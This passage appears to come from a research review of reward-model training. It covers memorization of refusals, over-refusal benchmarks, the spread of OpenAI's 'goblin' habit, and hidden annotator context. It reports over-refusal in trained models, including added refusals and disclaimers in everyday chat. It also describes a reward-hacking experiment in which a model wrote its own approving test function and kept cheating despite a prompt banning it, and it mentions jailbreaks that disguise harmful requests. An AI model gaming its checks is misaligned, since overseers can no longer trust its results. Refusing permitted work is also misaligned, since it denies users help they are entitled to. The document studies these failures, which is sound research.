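They used two datasets in which people talked to language models and judged the responses. PRISM has responses from 21 different models. They also used a balanced English-language part of Community Alignment, which has 137,000 pairs, with all responses written by a single model. For each dataset, they trained 25 reward models on different subsets, starting from a Llama model with one billion parameters. Each pair was used to train 20 of the reward models and held out from the other five. They split the data by user so that a reward model could not learn a held-out user's tastes from that user's other choices.

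For each pair, they calculated the average probability that the reward models gave to the right choice, first for those that had trained on the pair and then for those that hadn't. The difference is the pair's *counterfactual memorization*:

memorization = average probability when trained on − average probability when held out.

If the first average is 0.9 and the second is 0.3, memorization is 0.6. If both are 0.9, memorization is 0, because the reward models would have chosen correctly without seeing the pair. Memorization is also 0 if both are 0.3, so the researchers analysed the two averages separately too.

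The measure can detect learning that follows neither a context-free rule nor a context-conditional one. Suppose a dataset has many pairs in which an answer beats a refusal, and a few pairs with dangerous requests in which the refusal wins. The table shows how three idealized reward models would do on those few pairs.

| What the reward model has learned | Accuracy when trained on | Accuracy when held out | Memorization |
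|---|---|---|---|
| Answering is better | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Answering is better unless the request is dangerous | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Answering is better, except in these particular pairs | 100% | 0% | 1 |

The third reward model behaves like the second on its training data and like the first on a new dangerous request, so it is easy to mistake for a model that has learned the condition. Correcting a handful of exceptions one by one can also be an easy way to lower the training loss. In terms of Marty and colleagues' theory, it may take fewer bits than stating a complicated condition.

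Real reward models fall between these cases. Training on a preference for refusing one request for a weapon may change how a model scores responses to similar requests without affecting how it scores responses to requests about fraud.

To find out which pairs the reward models had memorized, Verhoeven and colleagues labelled every response for 84 features, including length, emotional tone, and whether it complied or refused. Some of the labels came from Mu and colleagues' rules. They then trained a small neural network to predict each of the three measures from the differences between the chosen and rejected responses, and estimated how much each feature contributed to the predictions.

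The table gives results for PRISM. A positive number means the measure tends to be higher when the chosen response has the feature and the rejected one doesn't. The numbers are on the scale of the regression, not in percentage points.

| Feature | Pairs that differ in it | Trained on | Held out | Memorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 35.2% | +0.18 | +0.30 | −0.12 |
| Partial compliance | 23.2% | +0.14 | +0.39 | −0.25 |
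| Meta-commentary | 11.9% | −0.11 | −0.22 | +0.11 |
| Disclaimer | 2.1% | −0.12 | −0.21 | +0.11 |
| Refusal | 1.7% | −0.07 | −0.12 | +0.02 |

When the chosen response complied and the other didn't, the reward models usually predicted the preference correctly, even on pairs they hadn't trained on. When the less compliant response was chosen, they were less accurate on unseen pairs, and training on those pairs recovered some of the lost accuracy. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models generalize to compliant responses but have to memorize refusals. Similarly, preferences for longer responses generalized, while preferences for shorter ones required memorization. The chosen responses in the most heavily memorized PRISM pairs were often very short, some only one word long.

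The evidence about refusals in the strict sense is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The reward models did worse when the chosen response refused, but refusal had almost no link with memorization (+0.02). The stronger links were with compliance, and with disclaimers and meta-commentary, which the researchers treat as further signs of non-compliance. In Community Alignment, the two responses differed in refusal in only about 14 pairs (0.01%), which is too few to support any conclusion.

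The refusals in PRISM may also differ from those in safety data. About 60% of the pairs come from conversations in which users had chosen to discuss their values or a controversial topic. A refusal there may be a refusal to take sides on a political question rather than to help with a crime. Users disagree about whether that is the better response, so their preferences may be impossible to predict from the prompt. A reward model can fit unpredictable labels only by memorizing them, so high memorization doesn't prove that there was a condition the model failed to learn.

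Training the reward models for three passes through the data probably increased memorization too. They were most accurate on held-out data after one pass, but the researchers continued, partly to study memorization. By the third pass, accuracy had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. A developer who stopped after one pass would probably see less memorization, though the general preference for compliance might be just as strong.

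The results may also not apply to larger reward models. A reduced version of the experiment with a three-billion-parameter model gave similar results, but many current reward models are larger, and Bai and colleagues found that larger models were better at keeping helpfulness and harmlessness apart. The results are also correlational, so a feature associated with memorization may not cause it and may only occur alongside whatever makes a pair hard to learn. The estimates are noisy because each pair has only five held-out reward models.

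The study also found predictors of memorization that have nothing to do with what the user needs. In PRISM, the strongest was which language models had written the two responses. The reward models had learned to favour the styles of certain models, and memorized the cases where the user chose a less favoured model's response. In Community Alignment, the reward models memorized the choices of users with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment.

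### Why the error goes in different directions

The studies differ on whether reward models favour refusing or complying, and how often refusals won or lost in the training data can largely explain why. In OpenAI's first safety data, good refusals outnumbered bad ones by three to one. In Anthropic's harmlessness data, evasive replies often won, but on helpfulness prompts the preference was reversed. PRISM consists mostly of ordinary conversation, where users usually want an answer.

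How often refusals win overall affects even a reward model that uses the prompt as well as it can. When a prompt is ambiguous, the best prediction combines that rate with the evidence in the prompt. If a phrasing is twice as common in safe requests as in dangerous ones, the odds that the refusal wins for a prompt with that phrasing are half the overall odds in the data.

| Refusals that win and lose in the data | Odds that a refusal wins for this phrasing | Preferred response |
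|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | Refusal |
| 1 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | Answer |
| 1 to 9 | 0.06 to 1 | Answer |

For clear-cut requests, the evidence in the prompt outweighs the imbalance, so all three reward models would agree. The imbalance matters most for borderline requests, where over-refusal tends to occur.

The balance also depends on who judges the responses. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Pasch, which found that language models are more likely than people to prefer refusals of sensitive prompts. Developers who replace human annotators with a language model may therefore get more labels that favour refusing. Preferences also differ between language models. In the 2026 study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only judge that tended to disfavour responses expressing a personal stance without a disclaimer about being an AI.

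The instructions given to a judge can matter more than whether the judge is human. The AI labels in *Constitutional AI* produced a less evasive assistant than the human labels they replaced, because the principles and the earlier training steps favoured responses that engaged with the request. However, *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) cites recent work in which language models' judgments of harmfulness were sometimes close to chance on red-teaming data unlike what they had seen before.

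Labels from users have the opposite weakness, because people like getting what they ask for. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Let Them Down Easy!* by having 480 participants rate 3,840 responses to requests that could be innocent or malicious. For example, a participant asked a chatbot for classic jokes, either as a humorist compiling a book or as someone who wanted to turn the jokes against a group of people. The request was the same either way, and only the participant knew the motive.

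The user's motive had almost no effect on the ratings. Participants preferred full compliance even when they were playing the malicious user. A reward model trained on preference pairs made from such ratings would learn to favour compliance whether the motive was benign or malicious, though compliance is appropriate only when it is benign. The participants were acting out assigned motives, so people with real ones may rate responses somewhat differently.

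Among the responses that held something back, participants liked *partial compliance* best. It gives general information without usable details and never says that it is refusing. It reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Zheng and colleagues also had six reward models score the strategies, and the models undervalued partial compliance relative to users' preferences. The reward models may not be wrong, because the study defines partial compliance as deliberately vague or incomplete while appearing cooperative, and a user might reasonably prefer to know that the language model is withholding something.

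*WildReward* (2026), a reward model trained on the reactions of real users, addresses part of this problem. A user who asked for something dangerous may complain about a correct refusal, so the researchers had a language model label each refusal as justified if the request was harmful and as false if the request was safe.

### Testing for over-refusal

Tests of over-refusal use safe requests that look unsafe, such as the question about the Python process. *aiXamine* (2025), a system for evaluating the safety and security of language models, combines several collections of such prompts and has a language model judge the responses. OR-Bench has a large set of these prompts, a harder subset of about a thousand, and a separate set of toxic requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) measures compliance on two sets of harmful requests, where it should be low, and two sets of harmless ones, where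 it should be high. A test needs both kinds of prompt, since OpenAI's first policy would have looked perfect on the harmful ones alone.

How often a policy refuses safe prompts can depend heavily on which prompts are tested. The policy that Mu and colleagues trained on corrected human data refused about 16% of the safe prompts in OpenAI's internal test, but only 4.5% of those in XSTest, a public collection of requests with alarming words. A policy can learn that "kill" is harmless in a question about software and still refuse to summarize a news story about a murder.

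Developers also disagree about which requests are safe to answer. RefusalBench, from the *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025), has 166 prompts in 32 categories that language models often refuse. It counts a refusal as correct in only three categories: harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide or self-harm. If the prompts were spread evenly across categories, a model that never refused anything would score about 91%. A high score is therefore evidence that a model is willing to answer, but little evidence that it can tell when to refuse.

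A preference for refusing can also fail to generalize to contexts where it should apply. *AfriGuard* (2026) found that language models rarely refused safe prompts in African languages. But they refused unsafe prompts in those languages less often than English translations of the same prompts, which were no more dangerous.

Most of these tests measure policies, and a policy's refusals can come from other parts of its training. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision* adds that refusal rates don't show whether the other responses were safe or helpful. A direct test of a reward model would compare its scores for a refusal and a helpful answer to the same safe request.

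Some developers do not rely on the reward model alone to get this comparison right. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) rewarded helpful answers to harmless prompts by averaging the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a recent scalar model, with one from GPT-5-mini, which was included to discourage refusals. This was a precaution and doesn't show how often the Skywork model would have preferred a refusal.

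Wang and colleagues broke down one reward model's accuracy by type of prompt. The model was highly accurate on both harmful requests and harmless ones that sounded alarming, which means it had learned a largely correct rule about when to prefer a refusal. But it made more mistakes on the harmless requests when the refusal had the richer style, so some of its preference for refusing in those comparisons came from a preference for style.

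## Do these preferences reach the behaviour of released models?

A released model can show a trait in the wrong context for two reasons. The reward model may have favoured the trait for every kind of prompt, so the policy earned reward for it everywhere. Or the developers may have rewarded the trait only where it belonged, and the policy picked it up elsewhere. Tests that score responses with a reward model, such as those for length and sycophancy, can't detect a trait that spread only in the policy.

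### Where the context gets lost

In the usual form of reinforcement learning, a policy gains reward but incurs a penalty for drifting from its starting point. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from the known formula for the best policy under this trade-off. For two responses to the same prompt, it implies

new odds = old odds × exp(reward gap / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty.

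Suppose a policy starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 of using the word "goblin" in an answer, whatever the system prompt. If β is 0.5 and the goblin version earns 2 points more reward under only one system prompt, the odds under that prompt rise to about 1 to 18. Under every other prompt, both versions earn the same reward, so the odds stay at 1 to 1,000. If the goblin version earned 2 points more under every prompt, the odds would rise to about 1 to 18 under all of them.

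According to the formula, a habit that earns reward in one context should stay there. Real training only approximates this, because a policy uses the same parameters for every prompt. An update that makes goblins more likely under one system prompt can easily make them more likely under others.

### The goblin case

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes this happening in a released product. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which was set by a system prompt. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality described a playful mentor and asked for "playful use of language". During reinforcement learning, OpenAI rewarded responses for fitting this personality, but only when the Nerdy prompt was present.

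After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time. With GPT-5.4, a few months later, users and staff noticed a much larger increase, mostly in metaphors. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in other responses. The remaining third came from conversations without the Nerdy personality.

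To find the cause, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other responses to the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to score responses containing either word higher. A reward meant for playfulness therefore favoured particular words. OpenAI doesn't say how large the reward gaps were. It also doesn't say whether the reward came from a model trained on preference pairs, but the policy would respond to the scores in the same way whatever their source.

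OpenAI also tracked the two words during training. As mentions increased in samples with the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it, though from a lower starting point. For a rare word, the formula predicts equal proportional growth when the reward favours the word equally in both contexts. The policy therefore changed roughly as if the reward had been context-free, even though OpenAI had applied it only with the Nerdy prompt.

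In ordinary use, the habit of mentioning goblins seems to have spread less evenly. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports a chart from OpenAI's post in which goblin mentions rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by 3,881% for the Nerdy personality, 737% for Quirky, 265% for Friendly and 64% for the default personality, but fell for Efficient and Professional. These figures compare two finished models, so they needn't match the trend within a training run. The habit may have spread mainly to personalities that resembled Nerdy, or the prompts for the more businesslike personalities may have suppressed it.

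### How the habit outlasted the reward

Goblins could spread through supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example responses, and developers often reuse a model's responses as examples. If a response that scored well under the Nerdy prompt contains a goblin and developers add it to the examples, the next model learns to imitate the whole response, including the goblin, and produces more such responses for developers to reuse. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

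A small share of the training data may be enough to teach such a habit. Bhalla and colleagues rewrote the responses to 5% of the prompts in a fine-tuning dataset to include goblins. For 5% of the prompts in a preference dataset, they added pairs in which the chosen response included goblins and the rejected one didn't. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on this data mentioned goblins in its answers to ordinary prompts. The planted examples weren't tied to any special context, so the experiment doesn't show that a habit can spread from one context to another.

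After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures, and it filtered creature words out of its training data. This kind of filter works better for a verbal tic than for a general manner. When Bhalla and colleagues tried removing the tokens that expressed a planted trait, the method was less reliable for broad traits than for specific ones.

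GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it was never offered with the Nerdy personality, so the habit no longer depended on the prompt under which it had been rewarded. As a stopgap, OpenAI told GPT-5.5 in Codex's instructions not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", which suppressed the words but did not remove the tendency to use them.

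*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post written before OpenAI's explanation, quotes Arena as saying that the pattern also appeared in its own traffic, which had no instruction against creatures. But when the blogger asked GPT-5.5 ten times what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, it never mentioned a goblin. The blogger took this and similar results as evidence that human feedback training was not the cause. That conclusion was too hasty, because ten responses without a goblin are compatible with a true rate as high as 26%. The questions also asked for creatures, favourite words or topics, while the habit mostly appeared in metaphors.

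OpenAI doesn't establish how much reinforcement learning and the reused data each contributed. Mentions of creatures rose during training even without the Nerdy prompt, which suggests that reinforcement learning spread the habit directly. But OpenAI reports no comparison run that removed only the reward or only the reused data. It also doesn't report whether its other rewards favoured or penalised creature words. The Nerdy reward stood out in the audit, but a weaker preference in a general reward could also have helped the words spread.

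### Can reinforcement learning spread a habit by itself?

A smaller experiment does not involve the reused data. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, to solve programming problems. The automatic grader had a loophole that let the model write its own test function, which could approve any solution. Exploiting a flaw in the reward like this is called *reward hacking*. All the training used one system prompt, "Programmer", and the researchers then tested the model under that prompt and three others. They also trained a version with an extra penalty, described below.

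| System prompt during the test | Hacking before training | After ordinary training | After training with the extra penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer (used in training) | 0% | 49.8% | 0.2% |
| None | 0% | 41.8% | 0% |
| Helpful assistant | 0% | 54.7% | 0% |
| Explicit ban on hacking | 0% | 53.6% | 0% |

The model cheated about as often under the other prompts as under the one used in training, even when the prompt forbade cheating. A habit learned through reinforcement learning can therefore spread to other system prompts without any reuse of data. However, all the tasks were programming problems, so the habit did not have to generalize as far as one that spreads from playful chat to technical work.

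The extra penalty applies when the model's responses without a system prompt drift from the original model's, so it discourages changes outside the training context, which the reward alone doesn't do. It removed nearly all the hacking, even under the training prompt, and kept most of the benefit of training. Accuracy under the Programmer prompt was 38.0% before training, 45.4% after ordinary training and 44.2% with the penalty. A conventional drift penalty also stopped the hacking, but accuracy reached only 40.7%.

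Zhao and colleagues also studied the word "goblin", using supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. They trained models to use the word under one system prompt and measured how often it appeared under others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B used the word in 56.0% of responses under that prompt and 39.4% under the others, a difference of 16.6 percentage points. When the training prompt described a playful mentor, as the Nerdy prompt did, the difference was 61.9 points, so the habit was largely confined to the training prompt.

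They attribute the contrast to how closely each prompt resembles the model's default persona, its behaviour without a system prompt. For each prompt, they averaged the model's internal states over 10,000 web texts and measured how far this average was from the one without a system prompt. Across 120 fine-tuned models, covering four behaviours and 15 training prompts, habits learned under more distant prompts tended to spread less. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

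This explanation only partly fits the spread of goblins among ChatGPT's personalities. It predicts that most habits of a persona as distinctive as Nerdy would not spread to the others. Reinforcement learning may spread habits more widely than imitation does, or the reused data may have caused much of the spread in OpenAI's case.

Earlier training can also make a model less likely to confine a newly trained trait to the context it was trained in. Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins without a system prompt, then taught it sycophancy under a specific persona. The difference in sycophancy between that persona and other prompts was 7.4 points, compared with 20.7 points without the goblin training. If the same holds at larger scale, a round of fine-tuning on reused responses could make the effects of later rewards spread further, even when those rewards are for unrelated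 traits.

### Removing one bias can strengthen another

A developer who finds that a reward model favours long answers can subtract a penalty for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* tests how this penalty affects a policy. The researchers trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

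The penalty shortened the responses from an average of 204 tokens to 170. But the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to whether it was right. The chance that a correct answer came with more confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%, where 50% would mean confidence carried no information. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty left both confidence and open-ended accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

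One likely reason is that hedges lengthen answers and many reward models penalize them. Changing "I'm not certain, but it may have been 1912" to "It was 1912" reduces the length penalty and may also raise the reward model's score. The researchers call this *reward bias substitution*, because correcting one bias pushes the policy towards another. The experiment doesn't show that overconfidence caused the loss of accuracy, because shorter responses may also leave a model less room to recall relevant facts before it answers.

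This is a trade-off between two traits, so it isn't spurious transfer in itself, but it shows a danger of correcting a reward without regard to context. The penalty per token was the same for an explanation as for a quick fact. It also made the policy more confident on average, even though confidence is appropriate only on questions the policy can answer.

The researchers also examined an earlier correction that estimates the overall relation between length and score, then subtracts it. On AlpacaEval prompts, it reduced the average strength of the correlation across all responses from 0.316 to 0.037 for five reward models. But among responses to the same prompt, the four recent models now favoured shorter answers on AlpacaEval, and all five favoured longer ones on grade-school math problems.

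Testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses may not reveal such problems. The researchers prove this with four hypothetical starting policies that share the same reward model, correction and test set. Every possible test on that set gives identical results for all four. After training, however, the correction works without side effects for one policy, works but strengthens another bias in a second, and leaves the other two worse off or no better.

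The outcomes differ because traits correlate differently in each policy's responses. A penalty on length will favour overconfidence if a policy's short answers tend to be overconfident, but it may be harmless if they usually keep their hedges. The proof shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how often it does. A developer therefore has to train or sample from a policy with the corrected reward and measure several traits, not only the one being corrected. The researchers surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found none that reported enough to rule out substitution.

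### When a trait ought to spread

Policies' tendency to carry habits into new contexts can also be useful. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues asked whether training at OpenAI could make good behaviour spread beyond the training tasks. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about serious risks and openness to correction. A language model then wrote realistic conversations that tested these traits in 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering.

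Each conversation came with its own criteria for a good response. In one, a user asks whether a medical trial that the model cited earlier is real. Under its criteria, a good response clearly retracts the citation and invents no references. In another, an engineer wants to change the firmware of 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes so that their lights look brighter for a visitor. A good response limits any update to a few robots and includes a plan to undo it.

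The researchers replaced 5% of the ordinary reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one that had the same amount of training on ordinary data alone. The new model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

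A stricter version used only conversations about health. The resulting model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, and 14 of those gains were significant. On a set of programming tasks that can be passed only by cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. In the reverse test, a model trained without any health or science conversations improved on health evaluations.

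To check whether the conversations alone could explain the gains, Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and instruction-following. This model did not improve significantly on any of the ten evaluations they compared, while the model trained with the original reward improved significantly on seven. The gains therefore came from the reward rather than from mere exposure to difficult situations.

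These results are strong evidence that rewarded behaviour can spread usefully, but they come from experimental models and many of OpenAI's internal evaluations. The average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points, on the 16 evaluations based on real user traffic. The researchers also accept that tests which look very different from the training tasks may depend on the same trait. For example, a model that has learned to be honest about medical evidence may also be honest about having failed a programming task.

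That shared trait makes the transfer desirable. Honesty is close to what Sen calls a basic value, one that applies whatever the circumstances. A taste for goblin metaphors suits only some conversations. The policy could spread both in much the same way, and both can resist a prompt. Zhao and colleagues' model kept cheating when the system prompt forbade it. When Jagadeesh and colleagues instructed their models to give bad medical advice, the average score of the model trained on beneficial traits fell by 0.12, compared with 0.25 for the baseline. Both models responded about equally well to a prompt that asked for careful medical help, so the resistance was mostly to harmful instructions.

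An evaluator has to judge behaviour by the standards of the new context to tell wanted transfer from unwanted. A rise in a trait's frequency isn't enough to separate the two, since some of the frogs in OpenAI's data were legitimate. The evaluations in the beneficial-traits study mostly apply the new context's standards, because they grade each response by what the evaluation's own task requires.

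The model trained on beneficial traits refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, though many of those requests may have deserved a refusal. Its refusal rate also rose in everyday chat, from 1.5% to 2.7% of conversations, and Jagadeesh and colleagues don't report how many of the additional refusals there were justified. They found that refusals didn't explain the improvements elsewhere, since the model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when they counted only cases where neither model refused.

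The same caution can be right in one conversation and questionable in another. One user was about to stop taking a benzodiazepine, a sedative, and asked only for calming films. The baseline listed some, while the model trained on beneficial traits first warned that stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Another user had itchy eyes every spring and asked for a definite answer. The baseline said hay fever, while the other model said hay fever was the most likely cause and added that it couldn't diagnose anyone online.

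## What do annotators leave unsaid, and how could it be recorded?

Whether someone with itchy eyes needs a firm answer or a cautious one depends on facts that the conversation may not contain, such as their medical history. An annotator comparing the two answers has to imagine who is asking, what they want the answer for, and what situation they are in, and often does so without noticing.

### Filling in the missing user

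Two careful annotators can disagree because they pictured different users. Suppose 77% of annotators imagine that "How do vaccines work?" comes from an adult who wants to understand the subject, and pick the long answer. The other 23% imagine a parent who needs something to tell a small child, and pick the short one. Two annotators chosen at random would then agree 0.77² + 0.23² = 65% of the time, without either of them making a mistake. Pitis and colleagues cite agreement rates about this low from earlier work.

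Measured agreement also reflects carelessness and close calls. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs twice, three days apart. They preferred the same response both times in 73.9% of pairs where they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% of pairs where they had first called one "slightly better". Differences between people can't explain why they changed their own judgments, though the sample is small and a switch to "about the same" counted as a change.

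*TaP* (2025) reports agreement of almost 80% among people, who could also declare a tie, and over 90% among language models. The models' higher agreement may come from shared assumptions about the user, so it doesn't show that those assumptions are more accurate.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied why annotators disagreed in two datasets where several people had judged each pair of responses. Annotators preferred different responses in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of the pairs with disagreement and assigned one or more causes to each.

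| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Task open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Assumed expertise of the user | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One prompt was a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses had 356 and 53 words. Either response could be right, depending on how much help the user wanted. The causes are the researchers' interpretations, and three of them agreed only moderately when they labelled the same pairs independently.

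A reward model can learn a firm preference even when annotators disagree. One trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on the winner, and still 1.34 points apart when some strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other.

Many projects remove disagreement before training. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five people judged most pairs. The researchers kept the three most similar judgments for each pair, then dropped pairs where even those differed widely or averaged out to a tie. Agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.878 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A later dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), uses a similar filter, on the grounds that large disagreements suggest an "overly subjective" task or annotators who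 missed something important.

*BenchPreS* (2026), which tests when a language model should apply a user's remembered preferences, kept only cases on which three annotators agreed. It excluded, for example, distinctive formatting styles that some annotators found readable in formal messages and others found inappropriate. Such filters make labels more reliable, but they can also discard the pairs that would best show how a preference depends on context.

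### What pooled comparisons add up to

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what ordinary training does with hidden context. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from students. Most come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model isn't given students' incomes, so it learns to give lower scores to answers containing information that a minority badly needs.

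Suppose answer A omits the grant and answer B includes it. For 60% of students, A is better by 1 unit, and for the other 40% it is worse by 5. If all students pick the answer that is better for them, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the best-fitting reward gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 in A's favour. But B is better on average, by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 units.

The result depends on how consistently people choose. If the students chose with the randomness that the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, the 60% would pick A only 73% of the time, because the difference matters little to them. The other 40% would almost never pick it. A would then win 44% of the comparisons, and the reward model would favour B. People's consistency can therefore indicate how much a choice matters to them, but a developer who sees only pooled choices can't tell whether a split comes from inconsistent choices or from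 disagreement between groups. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

Their main theorem states what training recovers instead. It ranks responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others:

Borda count of a = average, over the other responses b, of the probability that a beats b.

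This is because, at the loss's minimum, the reward model predicts as many wins for each response as that response actually had. The proof adds a small penalty on large scores, which changes the match slightly but not the order. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the response that won more often must have the higher score.

Borda count is the same as a majority vote when there are two responses, but it can overrule the majority when there are three. Suppose 60% of users rank A first, B second and C third, while 40% rank B first, C second and A third. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, which averages to a Borda count of 0.7. The reward model therefore ranks B above A even though most users prefer A, and it would rank A above B if the developer had left out C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social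 Choice* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of Borda count, which can reject an option that wins every head-to-head contest.

Strong preferences can also cancel each other out. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) describes one annotator who loves iced coffee and another who loves hot coffee. If the dataset doesn't record who made each choice, their pooled preferences look like indifference.

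The theorem assumes that annotators compare every pair of responses equally often and that the reward model can give each response any score. In practice, most prompts come with only two responses, and a neural network computes its scores from shared features, so they are linked. A real reward model's ranking may therefore differ from the Borda ranking. But the model still has to give a response the same score for users with opposite needs if nothing in its input distinguishes them.

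Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested reward models trained on HH-RLHF, where some labels reflect helpfulness and others harmlessness. The test used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a language model into a harmful response. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful response 52.4% of the time, and one trained only on the harmlessness labels did so 3.7% of the time. Training on both, without recording which aim applied, gave 25.1%. A prompt often gives some indication of the aim by revealing whether the request is dangerous, but jailbreaks disguise the danger.

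One remedy is to train reward models to predict a range of scores for each response. A wide range suggests that something unrecorded affects how good the response is. Ranking responses by the low end of the range reduced how often one model preferred harmful responses from 32.1% to 13.4%, while its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. This method penalizes responses whose quality may depend on hidden context, but it doesn't identify which context applies.

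### Two sources of error

Pitis and colleagues propose recording the context instead, and support this with a bound on the reward model's error. Let z be a possible context, such as "the user is a beginner", and p(z) its true probability given the prompt. Let g(z) be the true reward gap between two responses in that context. The overall gap G is the average over contexts, and p̂, ĝ and Ĝ are the reward model's estimates:

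G = Σ p(z) g(z) and Ĝ = Σ p̂(z) ĝ(z).

Subtract the second from the first, then add and subtract Σ p(z) ĝ(z). Rearranging gives

G − Ĝ = Σ p(z) [g(z) − ĝ(z)] + Σ ĝ(z) [p(z) − p̂(z)].

Errors in these sums may cancel. Replacing every term with its absolute value removes the cancellation, so it can only increase the total:

|G − Ĝ| ≤ Σ p(z) |g(z) − ĝ(z)| + Σ |ĝ(z)| |p(z) − p̂(z)|.

The first sum is the error in judging responses within each context, weighted by how common the context is. The second is the error in guessing the context, weighted by how strongly the model would prefer one response in that context. A wrong guess therefore adds little error when the model has no strong preference in the contexts it confuses.

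For example, suppose the long answer about vaccines suits beginners and the short one suits people in a hurry. Positive gaps favour the long answer.

| | True | Estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the user is a beginner | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Gap for a beginner | 2 | 1.5 |
| Gap for a user in a hurry | −3 | −2 |
| Overall gap | 0.5 | 1.15 |

The error is 0.65, within the bound of 0.65 + 0.70 = 1.35. Correcting only the model's probabilities would make its overall gap 0.45 and reduce the error to 0.05. Correcting only its gaps would make the overall gap 1.5 and increase the error to 1.0, because the wrong gaps had partly offset the wrong probabilities.

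A project that pays five people to judge an ambiguous pair might do better to pay fewer people and have them state the context they assumed. If an annotator writes down that they were picturing a beginner, a reward model can learn from their judgment what suits beginners, even if the real user wasn't one. Learning how often beginners ask the question requires facts about real users, which a hired annotator can only guess.

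Pitis and colleagues suspect that recording context is efficient because there are fewer relevant contexts than possible responses, so one context can settle many comparisons. They tested this with five invented user profiles. GPT-4 Turbo relabelled the test pairs in RPR, their dataset of preference reversals, as each user would. Their reward model, trained to use context, agreed with 52.8% of these labels without a profile and 80.3% with one. When GPT-4 Turbo inferred the profile from the user's earlier choices, agreement was 63.7% with two choices and 76.2% with 32. Real users are probably less consistent than profiles that one language model wrote, applied and inferred. But *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) also finds that a small set of preferences accounts for much of the variation between people.

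The bound doesn't show that recording context will help. A context could be so detailed that it names the better response, which would make judging the pair trivial but guessing the context as hard as the original problem. Recording context helps only if contexts are specific enough to settle a preference and general enough to guess.

### What annotation projects record

Existing projects record several kinds of information besides the choice, and each leaves something out.

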